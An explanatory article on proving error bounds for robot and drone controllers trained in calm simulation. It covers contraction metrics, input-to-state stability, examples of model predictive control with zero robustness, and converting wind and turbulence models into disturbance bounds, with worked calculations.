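# Certifying robot controllers against disturbances they never met in training

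## Nominal training, disturbances and certificates

A robot controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often have a computer learn this rule in simulation, where a crash does no damage. A certificate for such a controller consists of a function of the robot's condition and an inequality the function must satisfy. If the inequality holds throughout a region, it proves something about every motion there, for example that no gust or push below a stated size can move the robot more than a stated distance off its planned path. Such a proof is possible even after nominal training, in which the simulated runs include no external disturbances such as wind, pushes or a shaking floor.

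In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained uncertified controllers to hover small four-rotor drones in a simulator without wind, then tested them in simulated wind. For a 0.83 kg racing drone, five controllers from separate training runs each made ten flights in every condition. They crashed in 3 of 50 calm flights and in 5 of 50 flights through realistic turbulence with a mean wind of 8 m/s, a difference that could be due to chance. On a 27 g drone, controllers also trained without wind crashed in 36% of flights in turbulence with the same mean wind speed.

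Huang obtained these figures by flying and counting, and they do not carry over to another drone or another wind. A guarantee made beforehand about wind that was absent from training has to rest on how strongly the robot corrects its own errors in calm air and how hard the wind can push. An engineer can know both without simulating any wind.

### The equation of motion

The state of a robot, written x, is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next under given commands. For a drone, these are position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn; for a legged robot, they include the angle and speed of every joint. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into commands. Huang's policies, for example, set the speeds of four motors thirty times a second. In reinforcement learning, the computer adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise its average reward, a numerical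 score, over many simulated runs. The robot and policy together form the closed loop, in which the policy issues a command, the robot moves, and the policy uses the result to set the next command.

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, who trained a four-legged robot and later stood it in a wind tunnel, write the motion as

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ d̄.

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) is the part of that change due to momentum and gravity, whatever the commands are. The vector u contains the commands, and the matrix B(x) converts them into changes of state, so its entries are large where a motor has a strong effect. The disturbance d is everything else that pushes on the motion. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the disturbance bound d̄ is a single number that the length of d must never exceed.

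The disturbance d has the units of ẋ, so a force enters as force divided by mass. Huang estimates that an 8 m/s wind accelerates the 27 g drone by about 8 m/s² and the racing drone by only about 0.5 m/s². The size of d is limited, but d has no probability distribution. It may be steady, change rapidly, depend on where the robot is, or come from an opponent who wants the robot to fall.

The policy, written π, usually receives sensor readings y = h(x) and not the full state. Putting u = π(h(x)) into the equation gives

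ẋ = f_cl(x) + d, where f_cl(x) = f(x) + B(x)π(h(x)).

With d = 0, this equation describes the calm closed loop, the system used in nominal training. Wind adds a term but leaves f_cl unchanged, so we can infer something about motion in wind from facts about calm motion. However, the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that some errors do not simply add to the motion. An uncertain mass or inertia multiplies the effect of the commands, so a robot with an unexpected payload fits this equation only if the engineer can bound the resulting error over the whole region of interest.

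### Lyapunov functions, contraction metrics and input-to-state stability

A Lyapunov function V(x) is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases along any motion of the undisturbed closed loop. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum hangs still. If V strictly decreases at every state other than the target, the robot converges to the target.

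A contraction metric concerns pairs of motions, and needs no target. It is a matrix M(x), varying with the state, that defines the squared distance between x and a neighbouring state x + δx as δxᵀM(x)δx. The calm closed loop contracts at rate λ > 0 if

Ṁ + MA + AᵀM ⪯ −2λM, where A = ∂f_cl/∂x.

Here A is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change of state alters the motion, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes as the robot moves, and ⪯ means that the inequality holds in every direction δx. Intuitively, two copies of the robot that start close together converge at least as fast as e^(−λt), from any starting point. This naturally suits a robot following a planned path, because the path is one of the robot's possible motions and the real robot starts close to it.

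*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives two small examples that distinguish these ideas. In the system ẋ = −x + eᵗ, every solution goes to infinity, yet the gap between any two solutions shrinks as e^(−t), so the system is contracting even though it has no resting point. In the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂, every solution converges to the origin, and half the squared distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function. But ordinary distance fails as a contraction metric for this system, because near x₁ = 0, x₂ = 3, two neighbouring solutions that differ in x₁ move apart at first.

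Input-to-state stability brings the disturbance in. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, requires that for every starting state and every disturbance the motion satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup‖d‖),

where x is measured from the target, β fades to zero as time passes, γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, and sup‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. In words: the robot forgets where it started, and the error that remains depends only on how hard something pushes.

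A system that converges without disturbances can still diverge under a bounded one. In Sontag's example, ẋ = −arctan x + d, the state returns to zero from anywhere when d = 0, and x² is a valid Lyapunov function. But the restoring pull never exceeds π/2, about 1.57. A constant push of 1 moves the resting point to tan 1, about 1.6, and a push of 1.5 moves it to about 14. A push of 2 makes the state grow without bound. A contraction metric M prevents this because it requires convergence at one fixed rate λ at all distances. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that if M stays between fixed positive limits, a contracting system is input-to-state stable and its lasting error is at most proportional to the disturbance bound d̄.

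### Average results and uniform guarantees

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so a controller can score well despite rare disasters if its ordinary runs go well enough. Test results are averages too. In Huang's experiments, a classical hand-designed controller for the racing drone completed 50 flights in each windy condition without a crash. Fifty flights without a crash are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true crash rate of nearly 6%. The results also cover only the winds that the simulator sampled.

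In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their drone's controller in simulated wind rather than under nominal conditions. The simulator sampled a new wind for every run, which could be steady, turbulent, gusting or a mixture. The drone then completed 18 of 20 real flights among obstacles in the airflow of indoor fans. This is good evidence that the method works in a room like theirs, but it doesn't guarantee that the next flight would succeed. With only 20 flights, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

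A uniform guarantee holds for every state in a region and every disturbance within the bound. Its strength depends on which states and disturbances it covers, so anyone judging a certificate should check both.

| Statement | States | Times | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate in test runs | a sample of starting states | the length of the run | a sample |
| Lyapunov function for the calm closed loop | every state in the region | every later time | none (d = 0) |
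| Contraction metric for the calm closed loop | every state in the region, in every direction | every time | none (d = 0) |
| Error bound that follows from the contraction metric | every starting state from which the motion stays in the region | every time | every d with ‖d‖ ≤ d̄ |
| Input-to-state stability | every starting state | every time | every bounded d, with an error that may grow with its size |

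The rows for the nominal closed loop contain no disturbance, so proving the contraction inequality only establishes how the system behaves without disturbances. Deriving the error bound is a separate step, which also assumes a bound d̄ on the size of the disturbance.

"Every state" also usually excludes some states the robot could conceivably reach. Zinage and colleagues claim their guarantee only on a set of states that the training runs covered, and they assume that the robot stays inside it. If a gust carries the robot out, the guarantee no longer holds. A uniform guarantee can also be true but useless if the distance it allows is wider than the room. Crash rates describe ordinary conditions better, but the certificate is meant to cover gusts that were not sampled in training.

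### Where the disturbance appears

A method can include disturbances in the training runs, in the inequality used as a training loss, or in the final proof, and each choice is independent of the others.

In the training runs, the simulator physically pushes the robot. Tang and colleagues do this, and have no certificate inequality and no proof.

To learn a certificate, a designer adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, wherever the inequality fails. The penalty of Zinage and colleagues applies when the learned distance does not shrink fast enough, and it does not include the disturbance d. Other certificates include d in the inequality. Sontag's Lyapunov function for input-to-state stability must satisfy dV/dt ≤ −α(‖x‖) + γ(‖d‖) for every x and every d, where α and γ are increasing functions, and Dawson and colleagues describe similar robust variants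 of Lyapunov functions. Even these certificates can be trained without simulating disturbances. An additive disturbance of size at most d̄ can raise dV/dt by at most ‖∇V(x)‖d̄, where ∇V is the gradient of V, so the designer can add that worst case to the loss as a formula.

Zinage and colleagues introduce the disturbance bound d̄ only in the final proof, where they use it to derive an error bound from a result about undisturbed motion. They apply the resulting theorem after training.

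The phrase "trained without disturbances" need only describe the training runs, and it is worth checking wherever it occurs. Zinage and colleagues write in one caption that their policy was "never trained on external disturbances", but elsewhere they say only that it never trained on severe wind. Their proof is the same either way, because it depends on the closed loop that training produced, not on how training produced it. The difference does matter when comparing their method with other training methods.

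"Certified" also has two meanings. In aviation it means approved by a regulator, and Huang takes gust and turbulence models from the airworthiness standards behind such approvals. In the literature on learned controllers it means proved under stated assumptions, without inspection by any authority. If an assumption is false, the proof does not apply to the robot.

### The order of work

An engineer who wants a certificate from nominal training has five jobs, best done in this order.

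1. Set the bound. Choose d̄ from the winds, pushes and model errors that the robot should withstand, in the units of ẋ. Although nominal training does not need the number, the designer does: d̄ and the largest tolerable error together determine how fast the closed loop must contract.
2. Train the policy and the certificate function, together or one after the other. The simulator may be calm throughout.
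3. Check the inequality over the whole region. Training tests it only at sampled states, and Dawson and colleagues warn that a training loss of zero is merely statistical evidence that the certificate is valid.
4. Account for sensing. The inequalities refer to the true state x, while the robot acts on readings that may be noisy, late or incomplete. The proof has to include the resulting errors in the commands.
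5. Test the real machine under disturbances of measured size. No number of successful runs can establish a statement about every disturbance. A single run can refute one, though: if the robot leaves the permitted distance while the disturbance is within d̄, then an assumption is false or the check in step 3 went wrong.

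## Why stability in calm conditions limits the effect of a disturbance

A controller that corrects its own errors in calm air also corrects errors caused by wind, because it responds to an error whatever its cause. If it corrects errors at a known rate, wind of limited strength can sustain only a limited error. For a system with one state variable, this limit can be calculated exactly.

### One state variable

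Let x be the robot's distance from its target, and suppose the closed loop obeys

ẋ = −λx + d, with |d| ≤ d̄.

In calm air the error decays as e^(−λt). To solve the equation with wind, multiply both sides by e^(λt). The rate of change of e^(λt)x is then e^(λt)d, and integrating from 0 to t gives

x(t) = e^(−λt)x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−s)) d(s) ds.

The first term is what remains of the starting error. The integral adds up all past pushes, and a push from τ seconds ago counts only with weight e^(−λτ). Replacing every push by the largest possible one gives

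|x(t)| ≤ e^(−λt)|x(0)| + (d̄/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

Wherever the robot starts, its error settles to at most d̄/λ. Suppose λ is 2 per second and the wind can increase the error by at most 1 metre per second. At an error of half a metre, the controller reduces the error by 1 metre per second, as fast as the wind can increase it, so the wind cannot keep the error above half a metre. No smaller bound is possible, since a constant push of d̄ drives the error to exactly d̄/λ. The derivation uses only the size of d, so the bound holds however the push varies over time.

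### Many state variables

A real robot has many state variables, and an error in one can feed an error in another, so the ordinary distance from the planned path may grow for a while even in calm air. The contraction metric M(x) measures distance in a way that shrinks steadily, which makes the one-variable argument available again. Suppose that the calm closed loop satisfies

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA ⪯ −2λM and m̲I ⪯ M(x) ⪯ m̄I,

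where I is the identity matrix and m̲ and m̄ are fixed positive numbers. Because of these limits, a small displacement of ordinary length ℓ has a length between √m̲·ℓ and √m̄·ℓ in the metric.

Let x*(t) be the planned path and x(t) the real robot's motion. Let R(t) be the distance between them in the metric, which is the length of the shortest curve connecting them. Over a very short time h, R changes as follows.

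1. Without a disturbance, both states would follow the calm closed loop. The contraction inequality makes the squared length of every small piece of the connecting curve fall at a rate of at least 2λ, so the length itself falls at a rate of at least λ. R would shrink to at most e^(−λh)R.
2. The disturbance moves the real robot away from where the calm motion would have taken it. The shift is at most about d̄h in ordinary distance, and so at most √m̄·d̄h in the metric.
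3. The new distance cannot exceed the sum of these two lengths, so R(t + h) ≤ e^(−λh)R(t) + √m̄·d̄h.

As h goes to zero this becomes Ṙ ≤ −λR + √m̄·d̄, which is the one-variable problem with √m̄·d̄ in place of d̄. Solving it and dividing by √m̲, to return to ordinary distance, gives

‖x(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ (R(0)/√m̲)e^(−λt) + √(m̄/m̲)·(d̄/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The final error is therefore at most √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ. In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) prove the same bound for robots that follow a reference path.

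The factor √(m̄/m̲) can be large, and sometimes it reflects a real weakness of the closed loop. Take

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + d.

A constant push of d̄ holds x₂ at d̄, and x₂ drives x₁ until x₁ settles at 10d̄. Each variable on its own loses error at rate 1, so without the coupling the push would leave an error of only d̄. Ordinary distance does not contract in this system, but a metric that counts an error in x₁ one-tenth as much as an error in x₂ (M diagonal, with entries 0.01 and 1) satisfies the inequality with λ = 0.5. The factor √(m̄/m̲) is then 10 and the bound is 20d̄, about twice the error that the constant push causes.

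The same system also satisfies the inequality at the faster rate λ = 0.9, with diagonal entries 0.0004 and 1, but the factor √(m̄/m̲) rises to 50 and the bound to about 56d̄. A faster contraction rate can therefore come with a weaker guarantee, so √(m̄/m̲)/λ is a better basis than λ alone for comparing two certificates for the same robot.

### The disturbance bound enters after training

The number d̄ appears only in step 2 of the derivation, when the policy and the metric are already fixed. Nominal training can therefore suffice if it produces a closed loop that contracts fast enough in a metric with a moderate ratio m̄/m̲. The engineer then puts the strength of the wind into the formula. If the expected wind doubles, the error bound doubles, and the policy doesn't need retraining. The formula also gives a target for training, because keeping the final error below r requires a closed loop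 with √(m̄/m̲)/λ ≤ r/d̄.

Sun and colleagues first train a neural-network controller together with its metric, and introduce the disturbance only to prove the error bound. Zinage and colleagues work in the same order.

The derivation also assumes that, without disturbances, the closed loop can follow the planned path exactly. Sun and colleagues ensure this by building a controller that issues the planned command whenever the robot is exactly on the path. A policy without this property drifts off the path even without disturbances. The engineer can still use the bound, but has to add the mismatch to d̄.

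### Disturbances that grow with the state

The inference fails if d̄ describes only part of what the disturbance does. Consider

ẋ = −x + (1 + x²)d.

In calm conditions this is ẋ = −x, which contracts at rate 1 everywhere, with ordinary distance as the metric. An engineer who knows only that |d| ≤ 0.4 might expect a final error of at most 0.4. With a constant d = 0.4, however, the equation becomes

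ẋ = 0.4(x − 0.5)(x − 2).

The state converges to x = 0.5 if it starts below x = 2 and goes to infinity if it starts above 2. From x = 3, it exceeds every limit within about 1.5 units of time. If a constant disturbance d exceeds 0.5, no resting point remains and the state diverges from every starting point.

Experiments in calm conditions could not have revealed this problem, because with d = 0 this system is identical to the harmless ẋ = −x + d. Nominal training would produce the same policy for both, and the contraction inequality would hold for both. The engineer has to learn from the physics how the disturbance enters. For example, the force of wind on a robot depends on the robot's speed relative to the air, so the same wind pushes harder on a drone flying into it.

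The bound becomes valid again once it covers the whole disturbance term over a stated region. For |x| ≤ r, the term (1 + x²)d is at most 0.4(1 + r²), and since λ = 1, the final error is at most 0.4(1 + r²) too. For the argument to be consistent, this error must fit inside the region where the engineer bounded the term:

0.4(1 + r²) ≤ r, which holds exactly when 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 2.

A robot that starts within 1.9 of the target therefore stays within 1.9, and its error eventually falls to about 1.84 or less. Repeating the calculation with each smaller region lowers the bound to 0.5, the correct value. With r = 3, the calculation allows an error of 4, which is larger than 3, so it proves nothing about starts that far out. This is correct, because some of those starts do diverge.

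A disturbance can also be milder than its bound when it depends on the state. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) analyses a vehicle on a track, or a storage tank, whose motor or pump is stronger or weaker than in the model. At each time step the state x, measured from the target, changes to x + (1 + θ)u, where θ is the unknown error in strength. The controller sets u = −0.6x, limited to between −1 and 1. For every constant θ between −1 and 7/3, the vehicle reaches the target exactly, because the disturbance term θu shrinks to zero as x does.

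If an engineer treated θu as an arbitrary push, the guarantee would be too loose. For θ = 0.5, the push is at most 0.5 and each step removes 60% of the error, so the engineer could guarantee only that the final error is at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, when it is actually zero. Describing the disturbance by a single number d̄ is safe if the number is large enough, but it leaves out how the disturbance depends on u.

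### Predictive controllers that tolerate no disturbance

In the examples so far, a small enough disturbance does little harm to a robot that starts near its target, but some controllers that are stable in calm conditions lack even this tolerance. The known cases come from model predictive control, a method common in the chemical industry. The controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands that minimises a cost function, such as distance from the target plus effort. It carries out the first command, measures the state, and plans again. In the nominal version, the model leaves out disturbances, just as nominal training does. Engineers prove stability in calm conditions by using the value function, which gives the lowest achievable cost from each state, as a Lyapunov function.

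In *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) constructed systems in which arbitrarily small disturbances keep a model predictive controller far from its target. In these examples the state stays well inside the region where the planning problem has a solution, so the controller does not run out of permitted plans. The failures occur when the planner must respect limits on the state, or when it must end each plan at a prescribed place after only a few steps. The same four researchers published the journal article, *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004), which later work usually cites for these failures.

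One of the four, Andrew Teel, devised an example that a reader can check by hand. The state has two components, and at each step

x₁ becomes x₁(1 − u) and x₂ becomes ‖x‖u,

where the command u lies between −1 and 1. The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end exactly at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, only one plan achieves this: u = 1, which moves the state to (0, ‖x‖), followed by u = 0, which moves it to the origin. If x₁ is already zero, u = 0 reaches the origin at once. Without disturbances, the system therefore arrives within two steps from anywhere.

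If a disturbance adds a small amount δ to both components at every step, x₁ equals δ instead of zero after each step. When the controller replans, it issues u = 1 again because x₁ is not zero. It keeps restarting the two-step plan and never issues the u = 0 that would complete it, so x₂ grows without limit, by at least δ per step. A smaller δ slows this growth but does not stop it.

The cause is a jump at the line x₁ = 0, where the command switches from 1 to 0. The value function also jumps there, because a state on the line needs one step to reach the origin and a state just beside it needs two. A tiny push off the line therefore undoes a whole step of progress. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2003 that zero tolerance requires such jumps, in both the feedback and the value function, somewhere inside the region where plans exist. Zero tolerance cannot occur in linear systems with convex constraints,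 where the permitted set contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, observes that feedback from predictive control often has such jumps, and obstacles are one reason. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat behind an obstacle. Somewhere in front of the obstacle the command must switch from "go left" to "go right", so no continuous rule can bring the dog to the cat from every starting point. Wheels that cannot slip sideways have a similar effect. A shopping cart that stands beside its target and points past it must turn one way or the other before it can approach.

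The contraction argument assumes that the closed loop has no jumps, because the matrix A exists only where the closed loop has derivatives. A policy network made of smooth functions meets this requirement, but a policy that switches between separate modes may not.

### How much tolerance a continuous Lyapunov function gives

If the Lyapunov function is continuous, the closed loop always tolerates some disturbance. For predictive control, Kuntz and Rawlings credit this result to a 2004 article by Grimm and colleagues, who proved it for continuous value functions.

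In a closed and bounded region V(x) ≤ c around the target, every calm step taken outside a small neighbourhood of the target lowers V by at least some fixed amount a. Because V is continuous, there is a distance δ such that shifting the state by less than δ changes V by less than a. A disturbance smaller than δ therefore cannot raise V by as much as the step lowers it, so V keeps falling until the state is close to the target.

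Continuity is sufficient for tolerating small disturbances, but not necessary. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a controller that tolerates them although both its value function and its feedback are discontinuous. Its plans must end inside a region around the target, and a backup controller moves states from the edge of that region towards its interior. After a small push, the rest of the old plan, extended by one backup command, still ends inside the region, so the controller always has a usable plan with nearly the same objective value. In Teel's example, the plan must end at a single point, and any push makes the old plan unusable.

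These results establish that a tolerance δ exists, but not how large it is. The theorem of Allan and colleagues provides "some δ > 0" for every region of starting states, and the δ may shrink as the region grows. In the earlier system ẋ = −x + (1 + x²)d, d must stay below about 0.1 to keep every start up to x = 10 from diverging, and below about 0.01 for starts up to x = 100. Kuntz and Rawlings recall that a linear optimal controller, similarly, always tolerates some error in the assumed strength of the motors, but that researchers have constructed systems in which the tolerable error is arbitrarily small.

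Even a disturbance within the tolerance can leave a disproportionately large error. In calm conditions (d = 0), the system ẋ = −x³ + d has the continuous Lyapunov function x² and converges to zero from every starting point. But its restoring pull becomes very weak near zero, so a constant push d moves the resting point to the cube root of d. A push of 0.001 leaves an error of 0.1, which is 100 times the push, and a push of 0.000001 leaves an error of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the push.

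Sontag describes a robot arm that rotates about a pivot while its hand slides in and out. Standard feedback, with a spring-like pull towards the desired position and damping on the speed, brings the arm to any fixed target. But certain target movements, even within fixed limits, make the arm resonate, and its motion grows without bound. In the equations, the moving target acts as an added bounded force, just as a gust would. One difficulty is that the arm becomes harder to turn as the hand slides outwards, so the same damping slows its rotation less. The arm can therefore converge to every fixed target even though no single convergence rate λ holds at all positions and speeds.

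A proof that a learned policy is stable in calm conditions may be correct but still too weak for an engineer whose robot has to withstand a wind of 8 m/s. That engineer needs numbers for the rate, the metric and the disturbance.

### Conditions for the error bound

To claim a final error of at most √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ, an engineer has to establish five things.

1. A uniform rate. The contraction inequality must hold with one λ > 0 at every state in the region and in every direction. A good average rate is not enough, because a steady disturbance can carry the robot to the places where the rate is low and hold it there.

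2. A well-conditioned metric. The limits m̲ and m̄ must hold over the whole region, and their ratio must be small enough for the result to be useful. If M becomes nearly zero in some direction, two states can be close in the metric and far apart in the room.

3. An additive bound. The number d̄ must cover everything that the calm model leaves out, at its largest over the region and over all the commands that the policy can issue there. For wind, this means converting an air speed into a bound on ẋ at every speed and tilt that the drone may reach.

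4. A region that the disturbed motion does not leave. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, calls a set robustly positive invariant if no disturbance up to some size δ can take the state out of it. The error bound itself can supply such a set. Let r be the larger of R(0)/√m̲ and √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ. By the bound, the error never exceeds r while the robot is in the region. If the planned path keeps more than r away from the region's edge, the robot cannot get out, because at the moment of leaving it would still be within r of the path and hence inside. A path that runs closer to the edge needs a smaller d̄ or a larger certified region. Predictive control faces the same difficulty with limits on the state: Kuntz and Rawlings leave such limits out of their analysis because a nominal controller cannot guarantee to respect them once something pushes it.

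5. Actuators that do not saturate. Suppose a robot tends to fall over, so that ẋ = x + u + d, and the policy commands u = −3x, but the motor cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction. Near the upright position ẋ = −2x + d, so λ = 2, and for d̄ = 0.7 the formula gives a final error of 0.35. The motor reaches its limit at x = 1/3, slightly before that. Beyond this point ẋ = x − 1 + d, and under a constant push of 0.7 the robot keeps falling. The largest constant push it can withstand from upright is 2/3. Including the motor's limit in the closed loop before checking the contraction inequality exposes the problem, because the inequality then fails wherever |x| exceeds 1/3. The certified region ends there, and an error of 0.35 does not fit inside it.

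## Turning wind into a disturbance bound

Forecasts give wind speed in metres per second, but the disturbance bound d̄ has the units of ẋ. Wind changes a drone's velocity directly and its position only through the velocity, so d̄ is an acceleration, in metres per second squared. An engineer converts wind speed to d̄ by working out how fast the air moves past the drone, computing the drag force and dividing it by the drone's mass.

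### From wind speed to acceleration

If the drone moves at velocity v and the air at velocity w, the drone's velocity relative to the air is v − w. Hovering in an 8 m/s wind therefore produces the same drag as flying at 8 m/s through still air.

Two drag laws are in common use. In Huang's simulator, the force is −k(v − w), where k is a drag coefficient times the sum of the four rotor speeds. *Realtime Wind Estimation using Low Cost Quadrotor Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2026) uses a force proportional to |v − w|(v − w). When the wind doubles, the force on a hovering drone doubles under the first law and quadruples under the second.

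Huang estimated that an 8 m/s wind would accelerate the 27 g drone at about 8 m/s² and the racing drone at about 0.5 m/s². Huang attributes the difference to mass, since the racing drone is thirty times heavier and the two have the same drag coefficient and similar rotor speeds. The accelerations should then differ thirtyfold, but they differ only sixteenfold, so the estimates are accurate to within a factor of two at best. That is enough for an illustration, but a real certificate needs a measured drag coefficient.

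A simulator without wind can still include the drag of still air on a moving drone, so the disturbance d is only the change that wind causes. Under the linear law, this change is kw/m, where m is the mass, at any flight speed (as long as the rotor speeds stay the same). Under the quadratic law, it depends on the flight speed. When a drone flies at 5 m/s into an 8 m/s wind, the drag is proportional to 13² = 169, compared with 5² = 25 in still air. The difference, 144, is 2.25 times the 64 that the same wind adds at hover. A bound based on quadratic drag must therefore state the highest flight speed it covers.

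The disturbance includes more than drag. Tang and colleagues count any acceleration not due to gravity or nominal thrust, including the change in thrust when air flows through the rotors. Wind also twists the drone, and *Selective Sliding Mode Control Enhances Robustness of Aerial Robots Under Disturbances* (2026) bounds the twisting moment separately.

Errors in tilt can matter more than the wind. Schitz, Dauer and Mercorelli (2026), in *Trajectory Tracking Control Design for Autonomous Helicopters with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, compensate for the estimated mean wind and bound what remains by

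d̄ = 2 sin(δ/2)·f + w_max.

Here δ is the largest angle between the commanded and actual directions of thrust, f is the largest thrust per unit mass, and w_max covers gusts around the mean and other unmodelled effects. Near hover, f is about 9.8 m/s², so a tilt error of 5 degrees contributes 0.86 m/s². For the racing drone, that is more than an 8 m/s wind contributes.

### Gust models and their largest values

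The drag calculation needs a wind speed to start from. Aviation has two standard models, one for single gusts and one for continuous turbulence.

In the 1-cosine gust, the wind rises smoothly to a peak w_m and falls back to zero over a length ℓ:

w(s) = (w_m/2)(1 − cos(2πs/ℓ)), for 0 ≤ s ≤ ℓ,

where s is the distance the aircraft has travelled into the gust. The US rule for transport aeroplanes, eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, sets a reference gust of 56 feet per second (17 m/s) at sea level. The gust may take anywhere from 30 to 350 feet to reach its peak, and the manufacturer has to try enough distances in that range to find the worst response. Drones respond to much shorter gusts, and Huang's range from 5 to 50 metres in total length.

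A 1-cosine gust has a definite peak, so it gives a definite d̄. The regulator chose that peak by deciding how rare a gust must be before a designer may ignore it. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), the reference speeds represent gusts that occur once in 70,000 flight hours, and stronger gusts do exist.

Continuous turbulence is a random process. A spectrum describes how its strength divides between large, slow eddies and small, fast ones. For the component along the wind, the two usual spectra are

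Dryden: Φ(Ω) = σ²(2L/π) / [1 + (LΩ)²]

von Kármán: Φ(Ω) = σ²(2L/π) / [1 + (1.339LΩ)²]^(5/6).

Ω is spatial frequency, σ is the standard deviation of the wind speed, and L is a length typical of the large eddies. The Dryden spectrum is easier to simulate, because a simple filter turns white noise into Dryden turbulence. The von Kármán spectrum matches the small eddies of real turbulence better, because its power falls as Ω^(−5/3) rather than Dryden's Ω^(−2). L depends on the application. The FAA uses 2,500 feet, and Huang uses 10 metres for drones close to the ground.

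Both models are Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable has no largest value. Any finite d̄ therefore holds only with some probability over a flight. For Gaussian turbulence, the wind rises past a level k standard deviations above its mean at an average rate of N₀e^(−k²/2), where N₀ is the rate at which it rises past the mean itself. For high levels, the chance that this happens at least once in a time t is close to

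1 − exp(−N₀t·e^(−k²/2)).

Suppose the mean wind is 8 m/s, σ is 0.8 m/s, and N₀ is one per second. (The ideal spectra contain so much fine detail that N₀ is infinite, so the engineer has to leave out eddies too small to move the drone.) For a ten-minute flight of the racing drone, with linear drag:

| Level k | Wind speed | d̄ | Chance that the wind exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 m/s | 0.50 m/s² | practically certain |
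| 3 | 10.4 m/s | 0.65 m/s² | 99.9% |
| 4 | 11.2 m/s | 0.70 m/s² | 18% |
| 5 | 12.0 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 0.2% |

The first row shows an easy mistake. If an engineer computes d̄ from a mean wind of 8 m/s, the turbulent wind exceeds that bound half the time. The wind is unlikely to exceed the bound in the last row during one flight, but over a thousand such flights it has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once.

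These probabilities also depend on the tails of the Gaussian model, where it is least reliable. Huang notes that real wind contains organised structures such as gust fronts, which produce rare, large excursions. The FAA corrects for the non-Gaussian behaviour of severe gusts when it combines vertical and sideways gusts. It derived the correction from flights of an instrumented research aeroplane.

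### A tube for the racing drone

Let d̄ be 0.5 m/s², so that 8 m/s is the peak wind and not the mean. Let e be the drone's position error along the wind, and suppose that near hover the closed loop obeys

ë = −4e − 4ė + d.

The controller accelerates the drone back toward its target at 4 m/s² for every metre of error and brakes it at 4 m/s² for every metre per second of drift. This example ignores the time the drone takes to tilt.

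A brief push τ seconds ago leaves a position error proportional to τe^(−2τ), which is never negative, so pushes in the same direction always add up. The worst wind is therefore a steady one at full strength, which holds the drone where 4e = d̄, an error of 0.125 m. This is the exact worst case over gusts of any shape for a drone that starts at rest on its target.

For most learned policies nobody can calculate the exact answer, and the engineer has to rely on a metric. Take the state (e, ė), the rate λ = 1 and the constant metric

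M = [[6.5, 1.75], [1.75, 0.75]], with A = [[0, 1], [−4, −4]].

Multiplying out gives AᵀM + MA + 2M = −I, so the contraction inequality holds. The eigenvalues of M are 6.99 and 0.259, so the general error bound √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ is 5.19 × 0.5, or about 2.6. This bounds √(e² + ė²), which mixes metres with metres per second. It is also a valid bound on position alone, but about 21 times too large.

Using the actual shape of M gives a much tighter bound. The wind acts only on ė, and a disturbance of (0, 0.5) has length √0.75 × 0.5 = 0.433 in the metric. With λ = 1, the error therefore settles within a metric distance of 0.433. The largest position error at that distance is 0.433 × √(0.75/1.8125), or 0.28 m, where 1.8125 is the determinant of M.

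The general formula loses a factor of 9.3 here, about 3 from each of two assumptions. The first is that the wind pushes in the direction to which M gives the most weight. That direction is almost pure position, and wind cannot shift a drone's position directly. The second, used in converting back to ordinary distance, is that the whole error lies in the direction with the least weight, which is almost pure velocity.

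The remaining gap, from 0.28 m to 0.125 m, arises mainly because the calculation combines the slowest convergence with the most harmful push, and no single state suffers both. An inequality that contains d can check the two together. Schitz and colleagues use one of this kind, and have an optimiser search for a small ellipsoid that no permitted disturbance can push the error out of. For the present loop, a suitable function is V = 15e² + 6eė + 6ė². Along every motion,

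dV/dt = −V + d² − (3e + 6ė − d)² ≤ −V + d².

Once V is at most d̄² it stays there, which limits the position error to 0.136 m. The bound is still a centimetre loose because the set of errors that wind can cause is not an ellipse.

| Method | d̄ = 0.5 m/s² | d̄ = 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.125 m | 2.0 m |
| Ellipse from the joint inequality | 0.136 m | 2.2 m |
| Shape of M and direction of the push | 0.28 m | 4.5 m |
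| General formula | 2.6 (mixed units) | 42 (mixed units) |

The second column applies the same loop to the 27 g drone, and every entry is 16 times larger.

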